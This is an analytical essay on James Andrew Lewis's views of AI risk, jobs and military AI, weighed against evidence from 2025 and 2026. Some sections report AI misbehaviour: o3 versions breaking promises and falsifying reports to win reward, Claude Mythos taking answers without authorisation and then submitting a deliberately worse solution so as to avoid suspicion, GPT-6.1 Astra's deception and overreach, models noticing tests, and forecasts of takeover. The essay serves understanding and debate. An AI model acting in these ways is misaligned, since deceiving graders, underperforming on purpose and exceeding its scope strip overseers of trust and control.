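# James Andrew Lewis on artificial intelligence and national security

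## Who James Lewis is and why he calls AI a tool

James Andrew Lewis is an American writer on technology and national security, and a former diplomat and export-control negotiator. After leaving government he joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and came to direct its technology programme. His main subject is not artificial intelligence (AI), a loose term for software that does work that would otherwise require human judgement. The recent publications listed on his CSIS profile, *James Andrew Lewis*, are mostly about cyber defence. But he has written a few short essays on AI since 2018, and his view has been fairly consistent. He thinks that AI is a tool, that predictions of catastrophe repeat old mistakes, and that governments should be slow to write rules against harms nobody has yet seen.

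### Career

Lewis worked at the State and Commerce Departments as a Foreign Service officer and a member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service, according to Lawfare's *James Andrew Lewis*. The British defence institute RUSI says in its profile *James A. Lewis* that he was political adviser to the American commanders for the 1989 invasion of Panama and the 1990 build-up in the Gulf. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), where he is now a fellow, lists his work on the Cambodian peace talks, talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on conventional arms sales, and the negotiations behind the Wassenaar Arrangement, which it says he co-drafted.

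The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and has 42 member states, including Russia but not China. It coordinates export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. The members agree on one list of conventional weapons and another of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods, such as computer chips, that also have military uses. Each government applies the lists through its own laws and decides on each sale itself. Members also tell one another about certain sales and refusals, but they cannot veto one another's exports. Members of CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc, did have a veto.

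Lewis also spent part of his career loosening export controls. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and for much of the 1990s American rules treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies objected that foreign rivals would sell it anyway. CEPA reports that Lewis created policies and regulations that liberalised exports of encryption and of reconnaissance satellites, in support of national intelligence programmes. He does not mention the encryption fight in his main AI essays, so its influence on them is a guess. But encryption was an earlier case of software with military uses that Washington restricted and then largely freed from controls.

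His later diplomatic work concerned cyberspace. He drafted the 2010, 2013 and 2015 reports of the UN Groups of Governmental Experts on information security, at the direction of the chairs. These groups were small panels of officials and specialists who could publish a report only if every member agreed to it. The reports led to voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime. Lewis has also led long-running talks on cybersecurity and espionage with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute in Beijing. CEPA calls these talks "Track 1.5", meaning that officials attend unofficially alongside outside experts. CSIS and RUSI call them "Track 2", which would mean outside experts only.

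Lewis's experience as a negotiator shows in his writing about AI. When he discusses a possible AI agreement with China in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he recalls that in conventional arms talks the Chinese side always proposed thresholds that would cover American weapons and exclude Chinese ones. That experience may help explain why he asks whom any proposed rule would bind, and who would sign it, before he asks what danger it addresses.

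CSIS, where Lewis used to be a senior vice president, now lists him as a non-resident senior adviser in its Economic Security and Technology Department. He is also a Distinguished Fellow in CEPA's Tech Policy Program. CEPA (2026) announced that appointment on 1 May 2026, but he had the title by June 2025, when an interviewer used it.

### The essays on AI

His main writings on the subject, in order, are these:

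- CSIS's *Waiting for Skynet* (2018) grew out of an essay for the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for the US government, and argues that stories of robots taking over mislead.
- CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* (probably 2023) treats talk of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation, as the latest in a series of panics.
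- CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) locates the danger in early regulation that would choke innovation.
- CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* (2025 or early 2026) denies that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, that is, building up weapons in response to each other.
- *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (31 August 2026) doubts that states will agree to limit the use of AI in making such weapons.
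- Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, a CEPA roundtable of 21 September, includes a paragraph by him on the coming summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

Some of these dates are inferences. In the essay on impending doom, Lewis counts seven million Covid deaths "over three years", which suggests he wrote it in 2023. *A Real Risk* mentions the European Union's passage of its AI Act and was circulating by 11 June 2024. The arms-race essay was online by 17 March 2026 and gives his CEPA title, so he probably wrote it after mid-2025.

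Lewis's tone on AI has changed over time. In 2018 he said that computers could not yet think but that "eventually this will change", and he allowed that the record of past automation might be a poor guide this time. About five years later he called the existential warnings nonsense. He is calmer again in his August 2026 essay, where he grants that AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design and argues about what follows from that.

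### The premise

Most of Lewis's argument rests on a claim in *A Real Risk* that "AI is a tool that will make other tools more productive." He has in mind something like what computers did for accounting or engineering, with AI making a firm's existing machines, software and staff more productive. He expects this to take a while because innovators have to find out by trial what the technology is good for, as they did with the internet, where the benefits took years to arrive.

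The other half of the premise is that humans are in charge, which he put most directly in 2018. A speaker at an internet conference in China had said that nobody wanted the algorithms to take over the world. In *Waiting for Skynet*, Lewis replied that the speaker was wrong, because humans write algorithms and will decide what they do and how to use them. He called autonomous devices "something of an illusion". He thought people who fear them underrate human ingenuity, which goes into controlling machines as well as building them.

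Lewis applies the same idea in his later essays. If AI is a tool, it improves particular steps in a process and leaves the other steps as hard as they were. So in *AI and Arms Races* he objects that commentators jump from better software to greater national power and skip the steps in between. He also accepts that AI helps with the design of biological weapons, but points out that the weapons remain unpredictable, awkward to deploy, and as likely to infect the attacker as the target. One can accept this reasoning and still disagree with him about how many steps AI now covers, which is a factual question whose answer has changed quickly.

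The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view similar to Lewis's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose treating AI as a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed economies. Calling AI a tool therefore need not imply that its effects are minor.

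When Lewis calls AI a tool in his essays, he is claiming that it has no aims of its own, that people stay in control of it, and that its adoption is gradual. None of these claims implies the others. A forest fire has no aims, but people often lose control of fires. People could also keep full control of a technology that spread through an economy in eighteen months. Lewis's dismissal of the idea that machines will take over the world depends on the claims about aims and control, while his confidence that societies will have time to adjust depends on the claim about pace.

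### A hard case: the agent with a long job

An AI agent is a better test of the three claims than a hammer or a spreadsheet, which easily satisfies them all. An agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Given a goal, the agent opens files, runs other software, checks the results and picks the next step, perhaps hundreds of times, without a person approving each step.

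*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that measures how well such agents do paid work. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had done for money, in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about eleven and a half hours, and the average was closer to thirty. An agent gets the client's brief and the same input files the freelancer had. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass, and in October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%.

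Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026), the American developer of the Claude models, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that the figure was 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *A Real Risk*, Lewis had cited a remark by Meta's chief AI scientist that AI was not as smart as a cat and could not work out how to load a dishwasher. The point about the dishwasher may still be fair for robots, but the remark is badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do at a desk.

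Suppose a client asks an agent for a short animated advertisement and supplies a script, a logo and some photographs. The agent apparently has no aims of its own in the sense Lewis's argument requires, since the client chose the advertisement and the agent would have produced a floor plan if asked. But to finish the job, it has to set itself many smaller goals, such as drafting a storyboard, rendering a scene, and noticing and fixing a logo that has vanished in the fourth shot. No earlier tool did this. The index can't settle whether the agent has any aims beyond these, because the evaluators see only the finished files, and an agent with no aims of its own could score 2.5% or 41.3%.

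Even if Lewis is right about aims, the point supports his case less than it seems to. Emily Otto, a CEPA fellow who wrote in the same September roundtable as Lewis, worries about imprecise instructions that a system carries out in a "catastrophic yet technically correct direction". This could happen without the machine wanting anything, because the aim is a human's, badly stated, and the agent is good at pursuing it. This is a fairly old complaint about tools, but it gets more serious as they take on longer jobs.

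The client keeps the authority to decide, but supervising the work is harder. A person chose to use the agent, wrote the brief and can refuse the result, and the index's evaluators refused nearly three in five of Fable 5.2's results. But the agent does a day or more of what used to be human work between the brief and the delivery, and quite possibly no human looks at any of it. Checking the finished product is fairly easy for an advertisement but much harder for a large piece of software, where the fault may lie in something the client never thinks to open.

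Lewis's remark that humans write the algorithms also fits older software better than it fits these systems. Engineers write the code that trains a model, but the training then sets billions of numerical values that no person chose one by one, and the agent's behaviour at step two hundred depends on those values. Developers can still test a model, restrict what it can access and shut it down, but they have to keep doing so competently. The introduction to the September roundtable by Lewis and colleagues mentions "a series of autonomous agent breakouts" as a reason for growing concern, but Lewis's own paragraph, which is about managing rivalry with China, does not discuss them. His best reply is probably the one from 2018, that people are ingenious enough to control what they build. This is a reasonable forecast about engineers and managers, with a good deal of industrial history behind it,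 but calling AI a tool does not guarantee that it will come true.

The claim about gradual adoption holds up better under the test. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% shows that agents can do more of a fixed set of projects, but the index doesn't measure how many clients hire them. It also leaves out work that depends on repeated exchanges with a client or on teamwork, which covers a large part of most jobs. And a client who knows that an agent succeeds two times in five, but not which two, has to check all five, which reduces the savings. Lewis describes this kind of friction when he says that firms must learn by trial where AI gives them an advantage.

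His own example of slow adoption, however, does not apply to AI agents. In 2018 he observed that the average car or truck on American roads was twelve years old, so even if fully autonomous vehicles went on sale the next day, they might need a decade to become the majority. Vehicles are expensive and last a long time. An agent is software, so a client can try one on the next project and drop it on the one after without replacing a fleet. The failure rate of agents slows their adoption, and so does the time firms need to reorganise their work around something they don't yet trust. The failure rate has fallen a long way in a year. The comparison with the internet seems fair enough for the reorganising, though Lewis never says how many years he thinks it implies.

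## His case against predictions of AI catastrophe and mass unemployment

Lewis argues against the warnings about AI in three CSIS essays: *Waiting for Skynet*, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* and *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*. He never sets the argument out in steps, but four claims do most of the work:

1. People have often predicted catastrophe, and the catastrophes did not come.
2. Nuclear weapons are the only technology that has ever posed an existential risk.
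3. AI would need to plan, deceive and think independently to become such a risk, and it can't. (In a later, weaker version, researchers disagree about whether it ever will.)
4. Social anxiety, competition for attention and commercial interest explain why people raise the alarm anyway.

He concludes that the warnings are wrong and that acting on them would do harm, mainly through regulation. He also cites the record of failed predictions to argue against fears of mass unemployment, and there the argument is much more persuasive.

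### The record of failed predictions

In *Rumors of Impending Doom*, Lewis lists earlier predictions of disaster, starting with the *New Republic*'s 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. In the early 1970s, other writers thought the planet could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. He also includes peak oil, the energy crisis and, less seriously, the zombie apocalypse. In *Waiting for Skynet*, he cites a 1920 play about robots taking over the world and the scientists who warned President Johnson in 1964 that "cybernation", a mix of computing and automation, would bring widespread poverty.

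The list is a fair reason to start out doubtful, because people who forecast disaster often underestimate how well others will adapt. The famine forecasters, for example, largely missed the new high-yield varieties of wheat and rice.

As evidence about extinction it is much weaker, because a record kept by survivors cannot contain an extinction. Imagine many planets like Earth, on some of which a technology has killed everyone. Every living historian, on whichever planet, looks back on an unbroken run of false alarms about extinction, and this is so whether the risk was tiny or large. The unbroken run therefore can't tell the historians how lucky they have been. (It doesn't show that the risk was large, either. And famine and unemployment leave plenty of survivors to write them down, so for those the record does count.)

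The argument from past false alarms also has an arithmetic problem. If ten past panics had each carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of all ten passing harmlessly would have been about 90% (0.99^10). Even at 10% each, it would have been about 35%. Ten false alarms are therefore roughly what one should expect if each carried about a 1% risk, and a 1% risk of human extinction would be well worth reducing.

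One of Lewis's examples is also weaker than he suggests. He cites a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly kill "tens of millions of people", and answers that Covid-19 killed seven million over three years. That is about the number of deaths that governments reported to the World Health Organization (WHO). Many countries tested few people and registered deaths poorly, so the WHO also estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. In May 2022 it put these at 14.9 million for 2020 and 2021 (range 13.3 to 16.6 million). This is still short of "tens of millions" if the phrase means at least 20 million, but it excludes deaths after 2021. The pundit had also predicted a very deadly pandemic shortly before one arrived, so the forecast is an odd choice for a list of panics that proved wrong.

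### The nuclear exception

Lewis makes one exception to his scepticism, for nuclear war. A few decades ago, he writes, a war with thousands of nuclear weapons would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies, and the missiles would have arrived in under forty minutes. He thinks the fear of AI is modelled on stories about that danger. Films such as *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* taught audiences that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk, and people now tell the same story about computers.

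But a single exception greatly weakens an argument from precedent. In 1940 a sceptic could have said, correctly, that no technology had ever threatened civilisation. By 1945 the atomic bomb had made that record a poor guide to the dangers of new technology.

Lewis also judges the nuclear warnings in two different ways. In *A Real Risk* he calls the post-1945 predictions of the end of human life "emotionally satisfying but statistically wrong". In the earlier essay he granted that the danger was real and said that dismantling arsenals had reduced it. If so, people were right to warn of it, and the fact that the war never came doesn't refute them.

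Lewis also sets a fairly low bar for "existential". Hundreds of millions of deaths and wrecked economies would be horrific, but they would not amount to extinction and might not be a permanent collapse of civilisation. If nuclear war counts as existential at that level of harm, AI would only have to cause the same level of harm to count too.

The nuclear comparison does support Lewis's case in one respect. A list of warheads and a map of cities are enough to work out roughly how a nuclear war would kill people, but no one can do this for AI, because accounts of an AI catastrophe involve many steps and informed people disagree about most of them.

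### Planning and subterfuge

In *Rumors of Impending Doom*, Lewis calls the existential warnings "nonsense with no basis in fact" and says the question is not whether they are right, "since they are not". About a year later, in *A Real Risk*, he writes that "most researchers are divided" on whether AI will ever be capable of the planning, subterfuge and independent thought that an existential threat would need. He doesn't acknowledge this large change. If researchers are divided, the risk is presumably unknown, and policymakers have to treat an unknown risk differently from nonsense.

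Other sceptics base their case on uncertainty. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) says nobody can prove or disprove that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually everything, will exist. He argues that officials have limited time and political capital, and that speculative fears can crowd out problems such as privacy and unreliable software. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) likewise accepts that extreme risks are possible and puts present harms first. This position is consistent with a real but modest risk, which Lewis rules out when he says such fears have "no basis in fact". But it depends on how soon the danger might come, and O'Shaughnessy's doubts about continued rapid progress look weaker after three more years of it.

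Since Lewis wrote, researchers have tested for something close to subterfuge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines models during reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's work and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The worry is that the model learns to aim for high scores instead of doing the job properly, as its developers wanted. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work.

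The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, got round this by changing what the model took to be true about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool on a coding job that it could finish only by using that tool.

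They ran this test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model planned to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception".

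Højmark and colleagues also recount an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, that is hard to describe without a word like subterfuge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without authorisation, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Lewis could fairly reply that none of this is independent, because the o3 versions were pursuing a score in a system that people built. The percentages also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, since they come from short coding tasks and one training run without safety training. But the developers did not want a model that breaks promises for points, and they got one as a side effect of training it to be capable. Such a model will look well behaved in any test that it predicts will be graded for good behaviour.

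Similar problems have since appeared in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company dropped the model's planned October launch in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a readiness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done.

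This episode also partly supports Lewis's case. People tested the machine, disliked what they found and kept it off the market, which is roughly the human ingenuity he was counting on in 2018. That worked because the tests caught the problem. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, doubts that tests will keep catching such problems. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in a November lecture in Toronto that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit.

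Christiano's main message in those lectures was that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development continues as fast as possible, Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip". For the next year alone, the figure is about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (interview in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is higher than the 10% figure because a system able to overthrow a government might not try.

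None of these is a forecast of extinction. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he considers the loss of human self-determination a disaster even if they didn't.

His numbers are also a well-placed expert's judgement and can't be derived from the experiments. A model that breaks its word on 87% of short coding tasks has shown that it will deceive when it expects to benefit, but not that it could keep a hidden aim for months, escape the people watching it, or defeat a government trying to shut it down. Extinction would also require the system to have the means to kill everyone and some reason to do it, or at least no reason to avoid it. The evidence from 2026 is about deception and has very little bearing on extinction. It is enough to reject the claim that predictions of catastrophe have "no basis in fact", but not nearly enough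 to establish a 50% probability.

In *Waiting for Skynet*, Lewis took reassurance from the fact that even those who thought AI was different admitted their fears were decades away. That reassurance no longer holds, because some of the best-informed of them now talk about the next few years. The shorter timeline at least makes the forecast easier to check. If there has been no takeover by late 2029, and development has not slowed, an estimate of 50% will look somewhat less credible relative to an estimate of nearly zero.

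### Why people are afraid

Lewis considers the warnings false and asks why people make them. He suggests that democratic societies lost faith in their ability to manage change after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2008 financial crisis and defeats in the Middle East. The internet gives rumours a huge audience, and frightening stories attract more attention than happy ones. Companies may also have commercial motives, and he mentions speculation that the leading firms want regulation because it would burden their competitors.

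In *A Real Risk*, Lewis compares fears about AI to the witch fears of the seventeenth century, which many elites and experts endorsed on "flimsy evidence". He tentatively suggests that rapid and apparently unmanageable change makes people anxious, and that witches then, or AI now, give that anxiety an outlet. He calls this explanation "unsatisfactory", but in the same sentence he describes fears about AI safety as related to the conspiracy theory about vaccines.

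Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false. Someone may check the stove three times because they are anxious, and the gas may still be on. But such an explanation can make the belief weaker evidence. If people would be alarmed about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their alarm is little evidence of danger, and we have to examine the machines themselves. Lewis is right about that much, and right that the endorsement of eminent people doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. But Højmark and colleagues did examine the machines. They trained two copies of a model on opposite beliefs and counted how often each one lied.

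O'Shaughnessy says more about commercial motives than Lewis does. He describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to Congress a licensing scheme that would not apply to what models could do at the time, and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. Talk of a distant danger can be convenient for a company, but withholding a finished model was costly for OpenAI. Constantin also reports Christiano as saying that the laboratories should stop work on better algorithms "right now", which would include the company whose foundation board he sits on.

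Optimistic predictions about AI also meet with suspicion. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the utopian excitement about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Lewis recalls the rosy forecasts about the early internet and concludes that people are bad at predicting the future of technology. That conclusion ought to apply to his own forecast about jobs.

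### Automation and jobs

Lewis says flatly that the fear of mass unemployment is wrong. He argues that machines have been replacing human labour for more than two centuries, and that despite predictions of lasting unemployment throughout that time, the result has always been more wealth and more jobs. *Waiting for Skynet* gives the example of the roomfuls of people whom large companies once employed to do calculations on adding machines. Manhattan did not fill up with former clerks holding signs that read "Will Compute for Food", Lewis notes, after the mainframe computer eliminated those jobs.

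The objection about survivors does not apply to mass unemployment, which would have left witnesses and statistics. Two centuries without a permanent version of it are therefore evidence against the prediction. There is also a known mechanism: machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the displaced workers find work producing those.

Lewis cites John Maynard Keynes in support of his case, but Keynes's 1930 essay, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, supports it only in part. Lewis writes in one essay that Keynes found fears of mass unemployment wrong in every instance, and in another that Keynes said automation creates more jobs than it destroys. The 1930 essay contains neither claim. Keynes warned there of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "a temporary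 phase of maladjustment", but instead of more work for everyone, he expected that a century later people would be four to eight times richer and need to work perhaps fifteen hours a week.

The mechanism also works only if people can still do some things better or more cheaply than machines. The economist Wassily Leontief pointed out in the 1980s that this condition had failed for horses, which were not put to other work once farmers bought tractors. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the rest. Whether AI will do the same depends on how many tasks it takes over and how fast, which can't be predicted from the history of looms and adding machines. Lewis partly admitted this in 2018, when he said that the past doesn't always predict the future.

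So far the data are mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found no widespread displacement, but it did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026), young Canadians were also losing ground in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, explains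 at least part of the decline.

An early loss of jobs to AI might well look like the French combination of less hiring and a steady headcount, though so might a temporary slump in recruitment. If a firm with a hundred employees loses ten a year and usually replaces them with ten beginners, hiring only eight cuts its intake of beginners by 20% but its headcount by 2%. A statistician would notice the first drop and could easily miss the second.

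None of the three studies found mass unemployment, so Lewis is right about that so far. But they cover only about four years, and his claim is about the long run. They also don't show the new jobs he expects AI to create. The American result suggests that AI may mainly hurt people who are just starting their careers. That matters for his own remedy, since in 2018 he named education for an AI economy as one of the immediate problems. Preparing people for skilled work is harder if firms stop hiring the beginners who would have learned it on the job.

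Lewis thinks the real difficulty is sharing the gains from AI, and that people confuse the risk of automation with a failure of social policy. *Rumors of Impending Doom* proposes treating AI as a question of how to allocate more wealth and leisure. He is not optimistic about this. Income distribution, he writes, "has not been a shining success for social policy for the last 30 years", and in 2018 he called the United States stingier than many other developed countries.

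He has good historical reason to worry. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, so the workers who smashed machines had some reason to doubt that they would benefit. Lewis doesn't say in these essays how a government should share the gains, whether through taxes, wages or shorter hours. This matters less if he is right about jobs, because people with jobs receive at least part of the gains as pay. If he is wrong, far more would depend on the social policy that he says has done badly for thirty years.

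## Military AI, strategic stability and the "arms race" with China

### Killer robots and self-driving cars

Lewis wrote for CSIS in 2018 that if the choice is between sending people or robots into combat, "the robot is ...", though he would rather have no combat at all. By 2024 he expected weapons to become more automated, and therefore more precise and agile. His example was air defence, where people are too slow to react to an incoming hypersonic missile (one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound). But he wrote in *A Real Risk*, also for CSIS, that "killer robots", or devices that act in combat without human supervision, "do not exist and may never exist" because they have the same trouble as self-driving cars in dealing with complicated physical surroundings.

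Whether such weapons exist depends on the definition. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, and some air-defence systems already do that. For decades, the US Navy's Phalanx gun has had a mode that detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without human action. Lewis could reply that sailors supervise Phalanx and can switch it off. He is presumably denying the existence of a machine that moves through a town and picks out people to shoot, and the comparison with cars fits that machine best.

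Self-driving cars have improved a great deal since he wrote, and "inability" is no longer a fair word for their performance. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own figure, which covers 271 million miles.

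On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but the problem recurred. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in other states but continued to operate on city streets.

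Self-driving cars handle ordinary driving better than people do, but they still get into trouble when someone has changed the road layout, as in a construction zone. This gives Lewis some support, because a battlefield is much more like a construction zone than an ordinary street, and an enemy changes the conditions deliberately.

The comparison also misleads because a cheap weapon, unlike a taxi, can be useful even if it often fails. If a drone costs $1,000 and hits a tank one time in three, each hit costs about $3,000, which any army would accept. A drone also meets few obstacles in the air, and some targets are easy to recognise. Since the 1990s, Israel's Harpy has been able to circle over an area and dive onto any enemy radar that switches on. It is far harder to tell a soldier from a farmer, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender. Waymo's record is therefore a reason to doubt that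 anyone will soon build a robot that can distinguish targets as well as a good soldier does, but not a reason to think that armies will wait for one before using autonomous weapons.

The evidence from recent wars fits this. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as still an aspiration. It reports real progress on partial autonomy, especially in the air, but describes people as still critical to the decision to attack. Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cite an autonomous Turkish-made drone that Libyan government forces fielded in 2020. A UN panel reported that this type of drone could attack without a data link to its operator, but did not establish that it had killed anyone that way. The claim that such weapons "do not exist"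 was probably too strong in 2024, and the claim that they "may never exist" looks even weaker.

Lewis prefers robots because they spare soldiers, but remotely piloted drones already do that. The usual argument for removing the pilot as well is that the enemy can jam the connection. Swope (2024), who works on aerospace security at CSIS, notes that remotely operated machines stop working when they lose communications, and he wants the United States to build machines that can "think, fight, and destroy without human direction". Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang instead call for binding rules requiring any autonomous weapon to shut itself down if it loses radio contact with its controllers, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024). Lewis has not said which approach he would choose.

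### Why Lewis denies that there is an arms race

In *AI and Arms Races*, written for CEPA, Lewis blames the phrase "AI arms race" on "intellectual laziness". He defines an arms race as an effort to keep a balance of military capability, in which one side builds weapons it believes will make it superior and the others build to match. Britain and its European rivals did this with warships in the late nineteenth century. German rearmament led Britain and the United States to build weapons hurriedly in the 1930s, and the Americans and Soviets competed in nuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s and 1960s.

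Lewis argues that AI differs from the weapons in an arms race because it is software, which is "not easily made lethal", and because dozens of private companies make it for profit, rather than two governments stockpiling it. The leading firms do not build weapons, and some American ones profess altruistic motives.

The profit motive is weaker evidence against an arms race than Lewis suggests. Krupp, Vickers and Armstrong built guns and warships for profit, and the naval race was still an arms race. A technology can also feed a military rivalry without being a weapon. Before 1914 France lent Russia money for railways towards the German frontier, which alarmed German planners because their war plan depended on the Russian army mobilising slowly. Lewis describes AI as a civilian tool that makes other tools more productive, and the same description fits a railway.

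Lewis says that in earlier races, counting battleships or missiles showed who led, though not whether anyone could use them well. AI can be measured by research spending, manufacturing, business adoption or the number of military systems that use it, and he says an artful selection of these will support any story. He thinks the data are mixed but favour the United States, which he says has twice as many private-sector AI researchers as China and almost three times the investment.

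He is right about the statistics, but countries can race without a reliable count, and not knowing who was ahead made the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union worse. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had at most a couple of dozen intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead.

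Finally, Lewis argues that better AI may bring economic benefits without military strength, because an army also has to buy the system, train people on it, supply it and change its tactics. He notes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal.

### Market share as the measure

Lewis trusts figures on company revenue and market share most. "The thing you want to measure is global market share," he said in NTD's *The Hidden Front in the US–China AI Race* (2025), and he asked whether the United States or somebody else was building the world's AI infrastructure. He rated the United States as leading in 65% of AI areas and China in 35%. He didn't list the areas or explain his method in the interview, so these figures are an experienced observer's impression and are now dated.

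Market share has the advantage that customers, unlike governments, pay for what works. But market share measured by revenue misses much of what China produces, because Chinese developers let people download many of their models for free. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that people have posted about 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen model.

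Lewis's use of this measure also implies a race of some kind, since one country's share can grow only if another's shrinks. In CSIS's *Experts React* (2025), he welcomed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and predicted that whichever country leads in making AI will be at the centre of the world economy. The plan, as reproduced by CNAS (2025), opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" that will bring economic and military benefits. Lewis accepts the rivalry and the large economic prize, and denies only that the contest is military. His argument therefore depends on how well commercial AI can be kept separate from military AI, and an American company tried to separate the two in 2026.

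### The Pentagon, Anthropic and Mythos

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, the company argued that today's models are too unpredictable and poorly understood to have lethal authority. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for all lawful purposes. When neither side yielded, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the US government had previously used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence contractors, including Amazon and Microsoft, had to certify that they didn't use them in military work.

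A few weeks later, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids. Anthropic held back the general release and gave selected companies access first so they could repair their systems. Rostoum notes that by spring the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos while the Pentagon's label was still in effect.

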